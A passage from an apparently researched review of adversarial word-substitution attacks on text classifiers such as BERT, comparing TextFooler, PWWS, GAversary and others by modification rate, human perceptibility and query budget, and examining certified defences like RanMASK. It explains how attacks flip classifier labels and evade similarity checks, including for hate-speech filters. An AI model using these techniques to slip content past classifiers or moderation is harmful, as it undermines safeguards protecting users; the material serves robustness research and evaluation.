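With HowNet alone, the attack was only about as successful as PWWS, though it changed fewer words. Much of its lead in success rate therefore depended on the language model.

The last row is surprising, because every adversarial text that can be made using only the words in both lists can also be made using RoBERTa-large's list alone. With the longer list, the search must have spent so many rounds on poor substitutes that 1,000 rounds were not enough to find some of the possible adversarial texts.

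The number of changes did vary with the difficulty of the task. When the attack on Emotion had to produce a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label, its success rate against the BERT-type classifier fell from 97.3% to 28.0% and its modification rate rose from 7.1% to 9.2%. In another test on Emotion, the modification rate rose from 5.7% for the smallest of four BERT models to 7.0% for the largest. But an attack that stops when the label flips would also tend to make more changes when the task is harder.

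### Modification Reduction on other attacks

MMR can also start from another attack's adversarial text. Ni and colleagues applied it to the results of five attacks on the AG News classifier: particle swarm, TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and the earlier Metropolis-Hastings attack by Zhang and colleagues. The modification rate fell for all five, according to a bar chart without exact figures.

This is better evidence for MMR than the comparison with plain RJA, because it shows a reduction whichever search produced the first text. It also suggests that all five attacks left some unnecessary changes or poor substitutes. But the paper doesn't compare MMR with restoring the original words one at a time, which might have removed many of the same changes with fewer queries.

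### Rounds and running time

On SST-2 with BERT, the results improved little after about 100 rounds, a tenth of the number in the main tests. Long texts may need more rounds. If a search keeps proposing additions to a nearly unchanged 19-word text, it has a more than 99% chance of choosing a given word at least once in 100 rounds. For a 280-word review, the chance is only 30% after 100 rounds and reaches 97% after 1,000.

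The plateau shows only that the search had stopped finding much better texts, which can happen long before a sampler converges to its target distribution, but Ni and colleagues interpret it as convergence. Their measure of convergence, the total variation distance, was 0.89 for RJA with MMR on Emotion. This distance normally ranges from 0 to 1, but other attacks in the same table have values as high as 1.40, so they probably use a version that ranges from 0 to 2. Even on that scale, 0.89 is far from convergence. Ni and colleagues don't explain how they estimated the distance over so many possible texts.

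The table gives the average time per text on Emotion, in seconds.

| Attack | BERT-type classifier | Smaller classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| TextFooler | 40.5 | 28.1 |
| RJA with MMR | 56.2 | 54.1 |
| RJA | 66.9 | 51.9 |
| Particle swarm | 73.8 | 55.1 |
| Metropolis-Hastings attack of Zhang and colleagues | 414.0 | 191.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 707.9 | 488.1 |

These times depend heavily on the software and settings. BERT-Attack and PWWS both follow a ranking, but BERT-Attack took about 1,000 times as long. RJA was also faster with MMR than without it against the BERT-type classifier, even though MMR adds work to every round. The paper doesn't explain why.

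RJA with MMR took 80 times as long as PWWS against that classifier, but it raised the success rate from 91.8% to 97.3% and reduced the average number of changed words from about 2.0 to 1.4. If the times are for 1,000 rounds and the plateau on SST-2 also applies to Emotion, running only 100 rounds would cut the time to about 6 seconds per text with little loss.

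## Are attacks that change fewer words harder to notice?

Ni and colleagues measure how imperceptible an adversarial text is by its modification rate and its semantic similarity score, neither of which involves a reader. Changing one word can make a text look obviously wrong or reverse its meaning, and a good paraphrase can change most of the words without making anyone suspicious.

"Imperceptible" can mean that an attack changes few words, keeps the meaning, produces fluent text, or doesn't make readers suspect that the text was altered. These meanings are close to the four constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, which illustrates them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

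| Requirement | Version that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Few changes | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Same meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Fluent text | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| No suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The "winter's" and "compares" versions each change one word, so even a one-word limit would allow them. Not every attack aims to meet all four requirements. Paraphrase attacks don't limit how much of the wording changes, and misspelling attacks accept errors as long as readers can still work out the words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) similarly distinguishes attacks that try to keep a text looking the same from attacks that try to keep its meaning the same.

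### One-word changes with different effects

Ni and colleagues show several attacks on the phrase "made a wonderful new friend" from the Emotion dataset. Four of the attacks flipped the label by changing one word.

| Attack | Altered text | Classifier's score for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | made a nasty new friend | 4.3% |
| TextFooler | made a strange new friend | 5.0% |
| Particle swarm | doomed a wonderful new friend | 0.92% |
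| RJA with MMR | made a lovely new friend | 0.80% |

All four have the same modification rate and count as successes, but only "lovely" clearly keeps the meaning. "Nasty" reverses it, so the classifier's new answer may be correct. "Doomed" changes what happened to the friend and makes an odd phrase.

TextFooler made a similar reversal in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". Replacing "hardly" with "just" turned the criticism into mild praise, and BERT changed its label from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence. In another review, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is grammatical and still sounds like praise, but few people would write it.

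### Asking people whether the meaning survived

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, to evaluate TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people judged each of 100 successful adversarial texts. They saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

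The paper proposes that an acceptable text should have an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The raters often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

These results are worse than earlier ones. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reported that people labelled the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. People tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. An attack that changes few words can therefore get a good similarity rating without preserving the meaning.

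In a separate test, workers saw a mix of original and altered film reviews from the MR dataset and judged which ones a computer had altered. They marked 57% of TextFooler's reviews and 19% of the originals as altered. Their accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. The new version requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its substitute and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts. It also rejects any change that a grammar checker marks as an error.

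| Measure | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's successes therefore depended on substitutes that the stricter limits would reject. Under the same limits, a better search method, the genetic algorithm, recovered few of these successes. It succeeded on 12.0% of MR reviews, even though it used more than 160 times as many queries.

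On MR, the stricter limits also reduced the modification rate from 18.9% to 11.1%, and workers' accuracy at spotting altered texts fell to 58.8%. The substitutes were also closer to the original words, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from changing fewer words. The limit on individual words reduced the attack's success the most. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the limit on whole texts raised it to 28.7%.

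### Suspicion and the number of changed words

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the effect of the number of changes more directly. They recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, to judge film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks on DistilBERT produced the altered versions. The original TextFooler paper used two human judges, and the original BERT-Attack paper used three.

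Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order. They labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether they thought a computer had altered the text. If they did, they picked out the words they believed had changed. They then tried to find the changed words in four more altered reviews, knowing how many there were in each. Finally, they compared these four with the originals.

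| Measure | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participant gave the correct label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Participant suspected a computer | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Participants gave the wrong label to 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the originals, so the alterations probably account for about 17 percentage points of the 28%. In the reviews they suspected, they found 45% of the changed words. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%.

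Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with anywhere from under 5% to 40% of their words changed. Reviews with more changes looked more suspicious, were less clear and preserved less of the original meaning. But the number of changes did not correlate significantly with whether participants gave the correct label or with the share of changed words they found.

This supports the idea that changing fewer words makes a text less suspicious, at least in short reviews. The number of changes could still affect the correct label, because the test looked for a linear trend across all nine attacks and the sample had far fewer reviews with low modification rates than with high ones. Two of the attacks also had a 20% limit, so they contributed no data to the upper half of the range. Because no text was longer than 50 words, the study cannot show whether readers would notice five changes in a 200-word review.

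Which attack made the changes had a clear effect on whether participants gave the correct label.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |

BAE and CLARE use language models that tend to pick words that fit the sentence. Participants found these two attacks' texts among the least suspicious of the nine, but labelled them only slightly more accurately than random guessing would. A word such as "nasty" can fit the sentence and still change the label a reader would give it. Participants found TextFooler's texts more suspicious, but labelled them almost as accurately as the originals.

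The study's results on grammar are harder to accept because Dyrmishi and colleagues may have read the questionnaire answers the wrong way round. They report that participants saw fewer grammatical errors in texts with more changes, while an automatic checker found more, and that participants were less suspicious of texts with errors. The questionnaire asks whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, then participants actually saw more errors in texts with more changes and were more suspicious of texts with errors.

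The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. In the first part of the study, CLARE apparently had the most errors and BERT-Attack the fewest. When participants compared the altered texts with the originals and said whether the changes added errors, BERT-Attack had the most and CLARE the fewest.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also combined automatic measures with human judgements, with similar overall results. Most of the attacks it examined fooled the classifier, but they often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the label.

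### Ratings of a one-word attack

Xu and colleagues used human annotators to compare their one-word SP-Attack with TextFooler and CLARE. The annotators rated similarity and fluency from 1 to 5 and said whether the original label still applied.

| Texts and attack | Similarity | Fluency | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 3.40 | 3.41 | 80% |
| AG News, CLARE | 3.37 | 3.33 | 82% |
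| AG News, SP-Attack | 3.47 | 3.39 | 87% |
| MR, TextFooler | 3.93 | 3.47 | 69% |
| MR, CLARE | 3.96 | 3.41 | 83% |
| MR, SP-Attack | 4.02 | 3.48 | 93% |

SP-Attack kept the label more often, but its similarity and fluency scores were almost the same as the others'. Annotators did not say whether they suspected an alteration.

The number of changed words may not explain why the attacks differ in how often they keep the label. SP-Attack can choose among up to 50 successful texts, whereas TextFooler stops at the first word whose replacement succeeds. About two-thirds of CLARE's successful texts on MR also had only one changed word, yet CLARE kept the label 10 percentage points less often than SP-Attack.

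### How many substitutes are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked individual substitutes against WordNet instead of asking people. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It lists "urge" only under another sense, so "I highly urge it" does not work.

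PWWS does not check which sense of a word a text uses. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 of its successful attacks on AG News texts, which contained 26,600 substitutions. Only 20.2% of the substitutions were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. A further 3.8% were the same word in a different form, such as another tense.

PWWS made an average of 6.4 substitutions per text, of which about 1.3 had the right sense. Changing fewer words would give it fewer chances to choose a wrong synonym. But if the error rate stayed the same, about three-quarters of one-word changes would still use a synonym from the wrong sense.

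Attacks that don't use WordNet offered even fewer WordNet synonyms. Of 30 candidates for each word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense when they came from the embedding that TextFooler uses, and 0.08 when BERT predicted them for a hidden word. These figures probably understate the number of acceptable substitutes, because a word can fit a sentence without being a WordNet synonym. An automatic tool also guessed the sense of each original word, and some guesses may have been wrong.

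### Why similarity scores miss changes in meaning

Attacks usually rely on similarity scores to reject bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee tested these scores on AG News items that TextFooler had altered. At the positions TextFooler had changed, they substituted one to ten words of a single type, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words, and measured each new text's similarity to the original.

Antonyms scored about as high on sentence similarity as synonyms did, and so did synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. Even when the substitutes were common words chosen at random, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types of substitute overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good substitutes from bad ones. Chiang and Lee point out that most sentence encoders do not learn to distinguish sentences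 that share most of their words.

Text length adds to the problem. Suppose an encoder represents a text as the average of its word embeddings, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An attack changes m of the text's W words, and each substitute has a cosine similarity of c with the word it replaces and 0 with all the others. The similarity between the two texts is then

sim = 1 − m × (1 − c) / W

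An unrelated word has c = 0. An antonym may have a high c, say 0.7, because it appears in many of the same contexts as the original word.

| Words in the text | One unrelated word | One antonym | Unrelated words allowed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.957 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.985 | 2 |
| 43 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 4 |
| 215 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 21 |

In a 215-word review, replacing one word with its opposite barely changes the similarity score, even if that word determines whether the review is positive or negative. If the substitutes are unrelated to the original words, a similarity threshold of 0.9 is equivalent to a limit of changing 10% of the words. Real encoders also respond to context and word order, so the formula is only a rough guide.

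TextFooler and BAE reduce this dilution by comparing only the changed word and the seven words on either side. In the model, replacing one word with an unrelated one then gives a similarity of 0.933, however long the text is. Chiang and Lee's main experiment used this window, and the encoder was still insensitive to meaning. The similarity scores were even higher when they compared whole texts.

Comparing individual words has different weaknesses. TextFooler's word embedding is built to keep antonyms apart, and Chiang and Lee found that a threshold on word similarity separated antonyms from correct synonyms almost perfectly. The threshold was much worse at rejecting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Other forms of the original word often scored higher than its correct synonyms, so a strict threshold favours changes such as "film" to "films".

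The grammar checker often misses the errors that such changes cause. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which the checker had found no errors and changed an average of 4.4 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. The checker then found an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. The stricter version of TextFooler used the same checker, so readers may still find new grammatical errors in its output even though its reported rate was zero.

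### GAversary's claim to be more subtle

GAversary, a genetic attack published in June 2026, changes more words than its rivals. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* nevertheless describes its changes as "typically more subtle". Each text in its starting population has up to five changed words. It picks which words to change at random, favours substitutes that fit the surrounding words, and stops as soon as one text changes the classifier's label.

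The table gives results against BERT.

| Texts and attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 |
| MR, A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 0.87 |
| MR, GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 |
| AG News, BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 0.93 |
| AG News, A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 0.91 |
| AG News, GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 0.88 |

GAversary changed an average of about four words per MR review and five per AG News item. These counts may depend more on the attack's starting point than on how many changes the texts required, because GAversary's fitness score doesn't penalize extra changes and the attack has no step that undoes unnecessary ones.

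The researchers based the claim about subtlety on their own reading of sample outputs, not on human ratings. Some samples support it. In a list of emotions, GAversary replaced "tears" with "crying", while BAE replaced it with "greed". In another review, GAversary changed "mr" to "mister", and BAE changed it to "love".

Other samples are easy to spot. GAversary changed "to portray themselves" to "to describes themselves", "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping" and "over the screen" to "over per screen". Its changes may often stay closer to the literal meaning, as the paper argues, but that does not make them harder to notice. The similarity scores don't show which changes are harder to notice, because they are nearly the same for good and bad substitutes.

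### Does an attack need to be imperceptible?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that real attackers need not hide their changes, because they want to get a text past a classifier and achieve some purpose with it, and may not care whether it looks strange. They therefore propose a new benchmark, Advbench, and report that their method has "higher practical value". A post on the Alignment Forum, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, also notes that many papers study imperceptible changes without really explaining why.

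*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* describes a case in which neither suspicion nor the number of changed words matters. People who download an illegally shared PDF may know that someone has altered it, but they don't mind as long as the content is intact.

But the attack still has to preserve the content, or the classifier's new label may be correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point about harmful text, arguing that hate speech has lost its purpose if readers no longer find it hateful, even if it fools the classifier. They also argue that unnatural text is not a relevant threat, because readers will suspect it. That holds for a phishing email, which has to deceive its reader, but not for the shared PDF. They acknowledge that the right criteria depend on the use.

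An attack has to preserve whatever determines the correct label, which is not always the whole meaning. In one news item, A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday", which made a fact wrong but left the topic the same. Conversely, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

Counting only texts that keep their correct label can change which attack looks strongest. Multiplying each of Xu and colleagues' success rates by the share of texts that kept their label gives a rough estimate of the adjusted rate, if the texts the annotators saw were typical.

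| Attack | AG News, all successes | AG News, label kept | MR, all successes | MR, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 52% | 72.4% | 50% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 69% | 90.0% | 75% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 72% | 93.5% | 87% |

On AG News, SP-Attack has a lower success rate than CLARE before the adjustment but a higher one after it. The three-point gap is small enough that it could depend on which texts the annotators happened to rate. On MR, the adjustment widens SP-Attack's lead over CLARE from about 4 percentage points to 12.

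## How should attacks and defences be compared across budgets?

A success rate means little without the word limit behind it. Let S(k) be the share of attacked texts whose label flips within k word changes. If a search always found the smallest sufficient change, then

S(k) = the share of texts with m*(x) ≤ k

S(k) is the cumulative distribution of m*(x), and a single success rate is one point on it. In the invented set of ten texts used earlier, one of which never flips, S(k) rises from 30% for one word to 50% for two and 90% for ten. For the same attack on the same classifier, one study could report a success rate of 50% because it allows two changed words, and another could report 90% because it allows ten.

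*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the same information for image classifiers, but as the share of inputs still classified correctly at each perturbation size. A real attack's success curve lies on or below the ideal S(k), because the number of words it changes is only an upper bound on m*(x).

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines written mainly for image research, recommends plotting accuracy against the budget. It notes that if an attack looks for the smallest change, researchers can run it once, sort the results by size and count how many fall within each limit. This also works for an attack that changes words in ranked order and stops when the label flips, because a lower limit would only end the run sooner. If the limit affects the search itself, as it can in a genetic attack, researchers have to run the attack again at each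 limit.

The guidelines also suggest checking that success never falls as the budget grows and that an attack with no limit reaches 100%. The first check applies to text, but the second doesn't, because m*(x) is infinite for some texts when the list of substitutes is short. The guidelines suggest summarising unlimited attacks by the mean or median distance. A single infinite value makes the mean infinite, as happens in the set of ten texts, where the median is 2.5 words.

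Few text studies report success at several word limits. Belde and colleagues reported it at four limits for one attack on IMDB reviews, and Guo and colleagues plotted the distribution of modification rates. Xu and colleagues measured success with exactly one word changed. *CERT-ED* plots a related curve, showing how accuracy falls as the guarantee covers more altered texts.

### Curves that cross

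A curve of attack success against word budget matters most when the ranking of two classifiers depends on the budget. Suppose changing one word is enough to flip classifier X's predictions on 40% of the texts, and changing five words is enough to flip them on 50%. For classifier Y, the figures are 10% and 80%. Y looks much more robust than X in a one-word test but much less robust in a five-word test.

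This happens often with images. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the usual perturbation size shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking on one dataset, and all ten defences by at least two places on another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that results at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a method's full behaviour, and it plots both accuracy and attack success against the budget. The studies covered here include no comparable count for text classifiers, but the mechanism doesn't depend on images. A classifier that relies on single keywords should have a differently shaped curve from one that spreads its evidence over many words.

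### The averaging trap

Average modification rates cover only successful attacks, so a stronger attack can look worse because it also succeeds on harder texts, where more words must be changed.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy texts | Flips all, changing 5% | Flips all, changing 5% |
| 30 harder texts | Flips none | Flips all, changing 15% |
| 20 hardest texts | Flips none | Flips none |
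| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Average modification rate | 5% | 8.75% |

B's average is (50 × 5% + 30 × 15%) / 80 = 8.75%. B does at least as well as A on every text, but its higher average makes it look cruder. The average is higher only because B also flips texts that A can't.

Published results can show the same pattern. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) modified the genetic attack to learn from earlier queries. On IMDB, accuracy under attack fell from 45.7% to 13.6%, while the average share of words changed rose from 4.9% to 7.6%. If both versions attacked a classifier with the stated original accuracy of 87.8%, their success rates were about 48% and 85%. The new version could have changed as few words as the old one on the texts where the old one succeeded, and an average of about 11% of words on the extra successes, or it could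 have changed more words on all the texts. We can't tell which from the averages. The figures for the old version also come from another paper, so the comparison may have other problems.

The average replacement rate can also mislead when comparing defences, because it can fall when a model becomes more robust. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) treats a higher rate as a sign of a more robust model. Suppose a defence protects the 30 harder texts from attack B and leaves the 50 easy ones as vulnerable as before. The average replacement rate falls from 8.75% to 5%.

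The simplest remedy is to compare modification rates only on texts that both attacks flip, and to report success rates separately. A and B would then tie at 5% on the shared texts, and B's 30 extra successes would give it a higher success rate. However, the comparison of modification rates leaves out the harder texts, and adding a weak attack shrinks the shared set.

Another remedy is to cap the modification rate and count every text that has not flipped by then at the cap. With a cap of 20%, A averages 12.5% over all 100 texts and B averages 11%. This average equals the area under the curve of the share of texts not yet flipped, up to a modification rate of 20%. Scionis and colleagues score image attacks by a similar area. The size of the gap between A and B depends on the cap, so a study using this measure has to state the cap.

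Ordinary averages are safer to compare when success rates are nearly equal. Li and Yang also tested the two parts of their method separately in a greedy attack on IMDB, and accuracy under attack stayed between 11.2% and 13.6% in every version. Ranking words from past queries instead of deleting each one cut the average number of queries from 1,134 to 430, but raised the share of changed words from 6.1% to 8.7%. Choosing substitutes from past queries lowered that share to 4.2%. Since all the versions flipped a similar number of texts, most of these differences probably come from the attacks themselves.

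### What else differs between attacks

Even a full success curve doesn't make two attacks comparable if they follow different rules. The list of substitutes, the similarity thresholds, the query limit and the word limit all affect the curve, and new attacks often change several of them at once.

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues on IMDB reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of the reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. The averaging trap can't explain the difference, because TextFooler did better on both measures. But Yoo and colleagues object that TextFooler filtered its texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack with a language model, so the two attacks searched different sets of texts. They make a stronger objection to comparing the genetic attack with Zhang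 and colleagues' Metropolis-Hastings attack, because the Metropolis-Hastings attack had no constraint to preserve meaning.

Recent comparisons still have this problem. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) compared its attack with eight others, each run with the settings from its own paper. BERT-Attack kept its 40% word limit, while TextFooler required a word similarity of at least 0.5. The new attack could try 30 substitutions before giving up. It averaged 27.5 queries with a success rate of 99.7%, but it uses a dictionary of substitutes that the researchers built beforehand by attacking many IMDB reviews. They treat building the dictionary as a one-time step, so the average excludes the queries used to build it.

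The contrastive-learning study limited one of its four attacks to 20 replaced words and ran the other three (TextFooler, PWWS and BAE) with TextAttack's default settings, which have no word limit.

Small samples also make attacks and defences hard to compare. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports that BERT-Attack had a success rate of 0% against RoBERTa and describes the model as remarkably resilient. The test used 20 texts, but the classifier got 13 of them wrong before any attack, so BERT-Attack tried only seven. If seven independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level.

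### Comparing searches over the same texts

Yoo and colleagues removed most of these differences by giving every search method the same substitutes and constraints. They also measured the share of changed words only on texts that every method had flipped, so each method's average covers the same texts. The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews with substitutes from WordNet.

| Search method | Success rate | Queries per success | Words changed on shared texts |
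|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Deletion ranking | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Plain greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

The particle swarm succeeded most often but changed about twice as many words as beam search on the same texts. It would rank first if a study reported only success and near the bottom if it reported only modification rates. The deletion ranking also changed about twice as many words as plain greedy search. This is direct evidence that a fixed order makes attacks change more words than necessary, at least on texts easy enough for every method to flip.

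In tests by Yoo and colleagues, particle swarm search needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, excluding one extreme case, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher. They recommend beam search for short texts and a ranked greedy attack for long texts or when time is limited.

### Success under a query limit

Researchers can also plot success against the number of queries, and for text attacks they do this more often than they plot it against the number of words changed. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, the ranked attacks succeeded more often on Yelp and MR when queries were scarce, but plain greedy search and beam search overtook them as the number of queries grew. On SNLI, the ranking often used more queries than it saved. The best search therefore depends on the query budget, just as the most robust classifier can depend on the word budget.

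Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, tried to make better use of queries by reusing results from earlier texts. Their attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, but also records how much each substitute lowers the classifier's score. When it meets a word again, it uses a statistical test to pick the substitutes that have worked best, keeping at most 30% of those on record. The record starts empty, so the query counts include the queries used to fill it.

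One comparison of attacks set limits of 30 to 750 queries per text on MR and 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp. BufferSearch flipped the most texts on every dataset. At the lowest limits it flipped several times as many as TextFooler and PWWS, but the gap closed as the limit rose. With no limit, BufferSearch used an average of 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler. Against BERT on MR, it used 86 queries compared with TextFooler's 145, and BERT's accuracy was 10.5% under BufferSearch and 9.5% under TextFooler.

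BufferSearch's savings came with a higher modification rate than TextFooler's in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, though the difference was often slight (18.1% against 17.7% for BERT on MR). Because BufferSearch skips some substitutes, it sometimes misses the strongest one and then has to change another word.

A shared query limit makes a comparison fairer but not complete. Yu and colleagues gave several hard-label attacks 500 queries each on three datasets of sentence pairs. TextHacker's success rate was 4.3 to 9.3 percentage points higher than TextHoaxer's, with similar modification rates. Because the queries and modification rates were about equal, TextHacker's higher success rate is easier to attribute to its search method.

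### Experiments that isolate the word limit

To measure the effect of a word limit, an experiment has to change only the limit. Three studies do this: the tests by Belde and colleagues, Jezabek and Singh's comparison of ten and forty misspelled words, and Yang and colleagues' test of PWWS with and without a 20-word ceiling. All three show that raising a fixed limit can increase attack success. None of them tests whether setting a different limit for each text works better than using one limit for all.

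PivotAttack's ablation comes closest to answering that question, but its formula can only loosen the fixed limit it replaces. The test of Modification Reduction on other attacks' outputs isolates the effect of removing unnecessary changes, not of setting a limit.

A suitable experiment would run one attack with a rule that sets a limit for each text, then run it again with a range of fixed limits on the same texts and with the same query budget. The fixed limits would give a curve of success rate against limit, and the rule would have to do better than the point on that curve with the same average number of permitted changes. The experiment should also include a run with no limit. If a ranked attack stops once the label flips and has enough queries, no limit can produce more successes than the run without one. A rule can then help only by saving queries or by ruling out adversarial texts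 that have lost their original meaning.

### How random masking certifies a number of words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, the certification method mentioned earlier. RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides a fixed share of the words in each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives to the most copies.

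Suppose an attacker changes d words in a text of h words, and each copy shows only k words. The share of copies that show none of the changed words is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attacker can't affect these copies. If more than half of all copies are untouched and vote for the correct label, that label wins whatever the other copies do. The table gives the share of untouched copies for a 40-word text.

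| Words changed | 50% hidden | 80% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 24% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | 12% | 50.2% | 72% |
| 4 | 5% | 39% | 64% |
| 5 | 2% | 31% | 57% |
| 6 | 1% | 24% | 51% |
| 7 | under 1% | 18% | 45% |

Hiding half the words certifies nothing here, because a single changed word is visible in half the copies. Hiding 90% can certify up to six changes, but only if the classifier labels nearly every copy correctly from four visible words. With five changes, 57% of the copies show none of the changed words. If the classifier labels 95% of those correctly, about 54% of all copies still get the right label, which is more than half, so the guarantee covers five changes.

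The guarantee holds for any substitutes, including misspellings and words that reverse the meaning. It is computed separately for each text, so each text has its own lower bound on m*(x).

### Certified counts by dataset

Zeng and colleagues report a median of five certified words on AG News with 90% of the words hidden, and two on SST-2 with 70% or 80% hidden. Hiding that many words on SST-2 reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3% or less. Sentiment often depends on one or two words, and most masked copies hide them.

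These medians are probably one too high. The printed procedure raises d from zero until the condition fails, then returns that value of d, which is the first number of changed words it could not certify. This would explain why the paper reports a median of one word on SST-2 with only 20% of the words hidden. At that rate, changing one word affects about 80% of the copies, so no guarantee is possible. If the software follows the printed procedure, the medians should be four and one. The one-word median that *MaskPure* reports with 10% of the words hidden has the same problem.

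The procedure also assumes that untouched copies are as accurate as the rest. But an attacker would choose the words the classifier relies on most, and copies that hide those words are more likely to be wrong. In the 40-word example with 90% of the words hidden, suppose 80% of all copies vote for the correct label. The published approximation certifies four changes, while a strict worst-case calculation certifies three.

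*CERT-ED* deletes words at random instead of masking them, so its guarantee, unlike RanMASK's, covers word insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The table compares the two methods in the same study, with RoBERTa as the underlying classifier.

| Texts | Average length | Share hidden or deleted | RanMASK: accuracy, median | CERT-ED: accuracy, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 80% | 93.9%, 2 words | 93.3%, 2 edits |
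| IMDB | 231 words | 90% | 86.9%, 2 words | 88.3%, 2 edits |
| Spam emails | 228 words | 90% | 97.7%, 6 words | 97.8%, 6 edits |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 90% | 97.9%, 6 words | 98.3%, 6 edits |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 words | 95% | 90.1%, 7 words | 92.1%, 8 edits |

RanMASK's median on AG News is two here, but Zeng and colleagues reported three for the same masking rate. The difference is consistent with the suspected counting error.

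The counts depend heavily on the deletion rate. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, the chance that all d substituted words are deleted is 0.9^d, which falls below half at d = 7. CERT-ED can therefore certify at most six changes at this rate, however long the text is. The medians for spam emails and LUN are both six, so at least half of those texts reach this limit. Some of them may tolerate many more changes than CERT-ED can certify.

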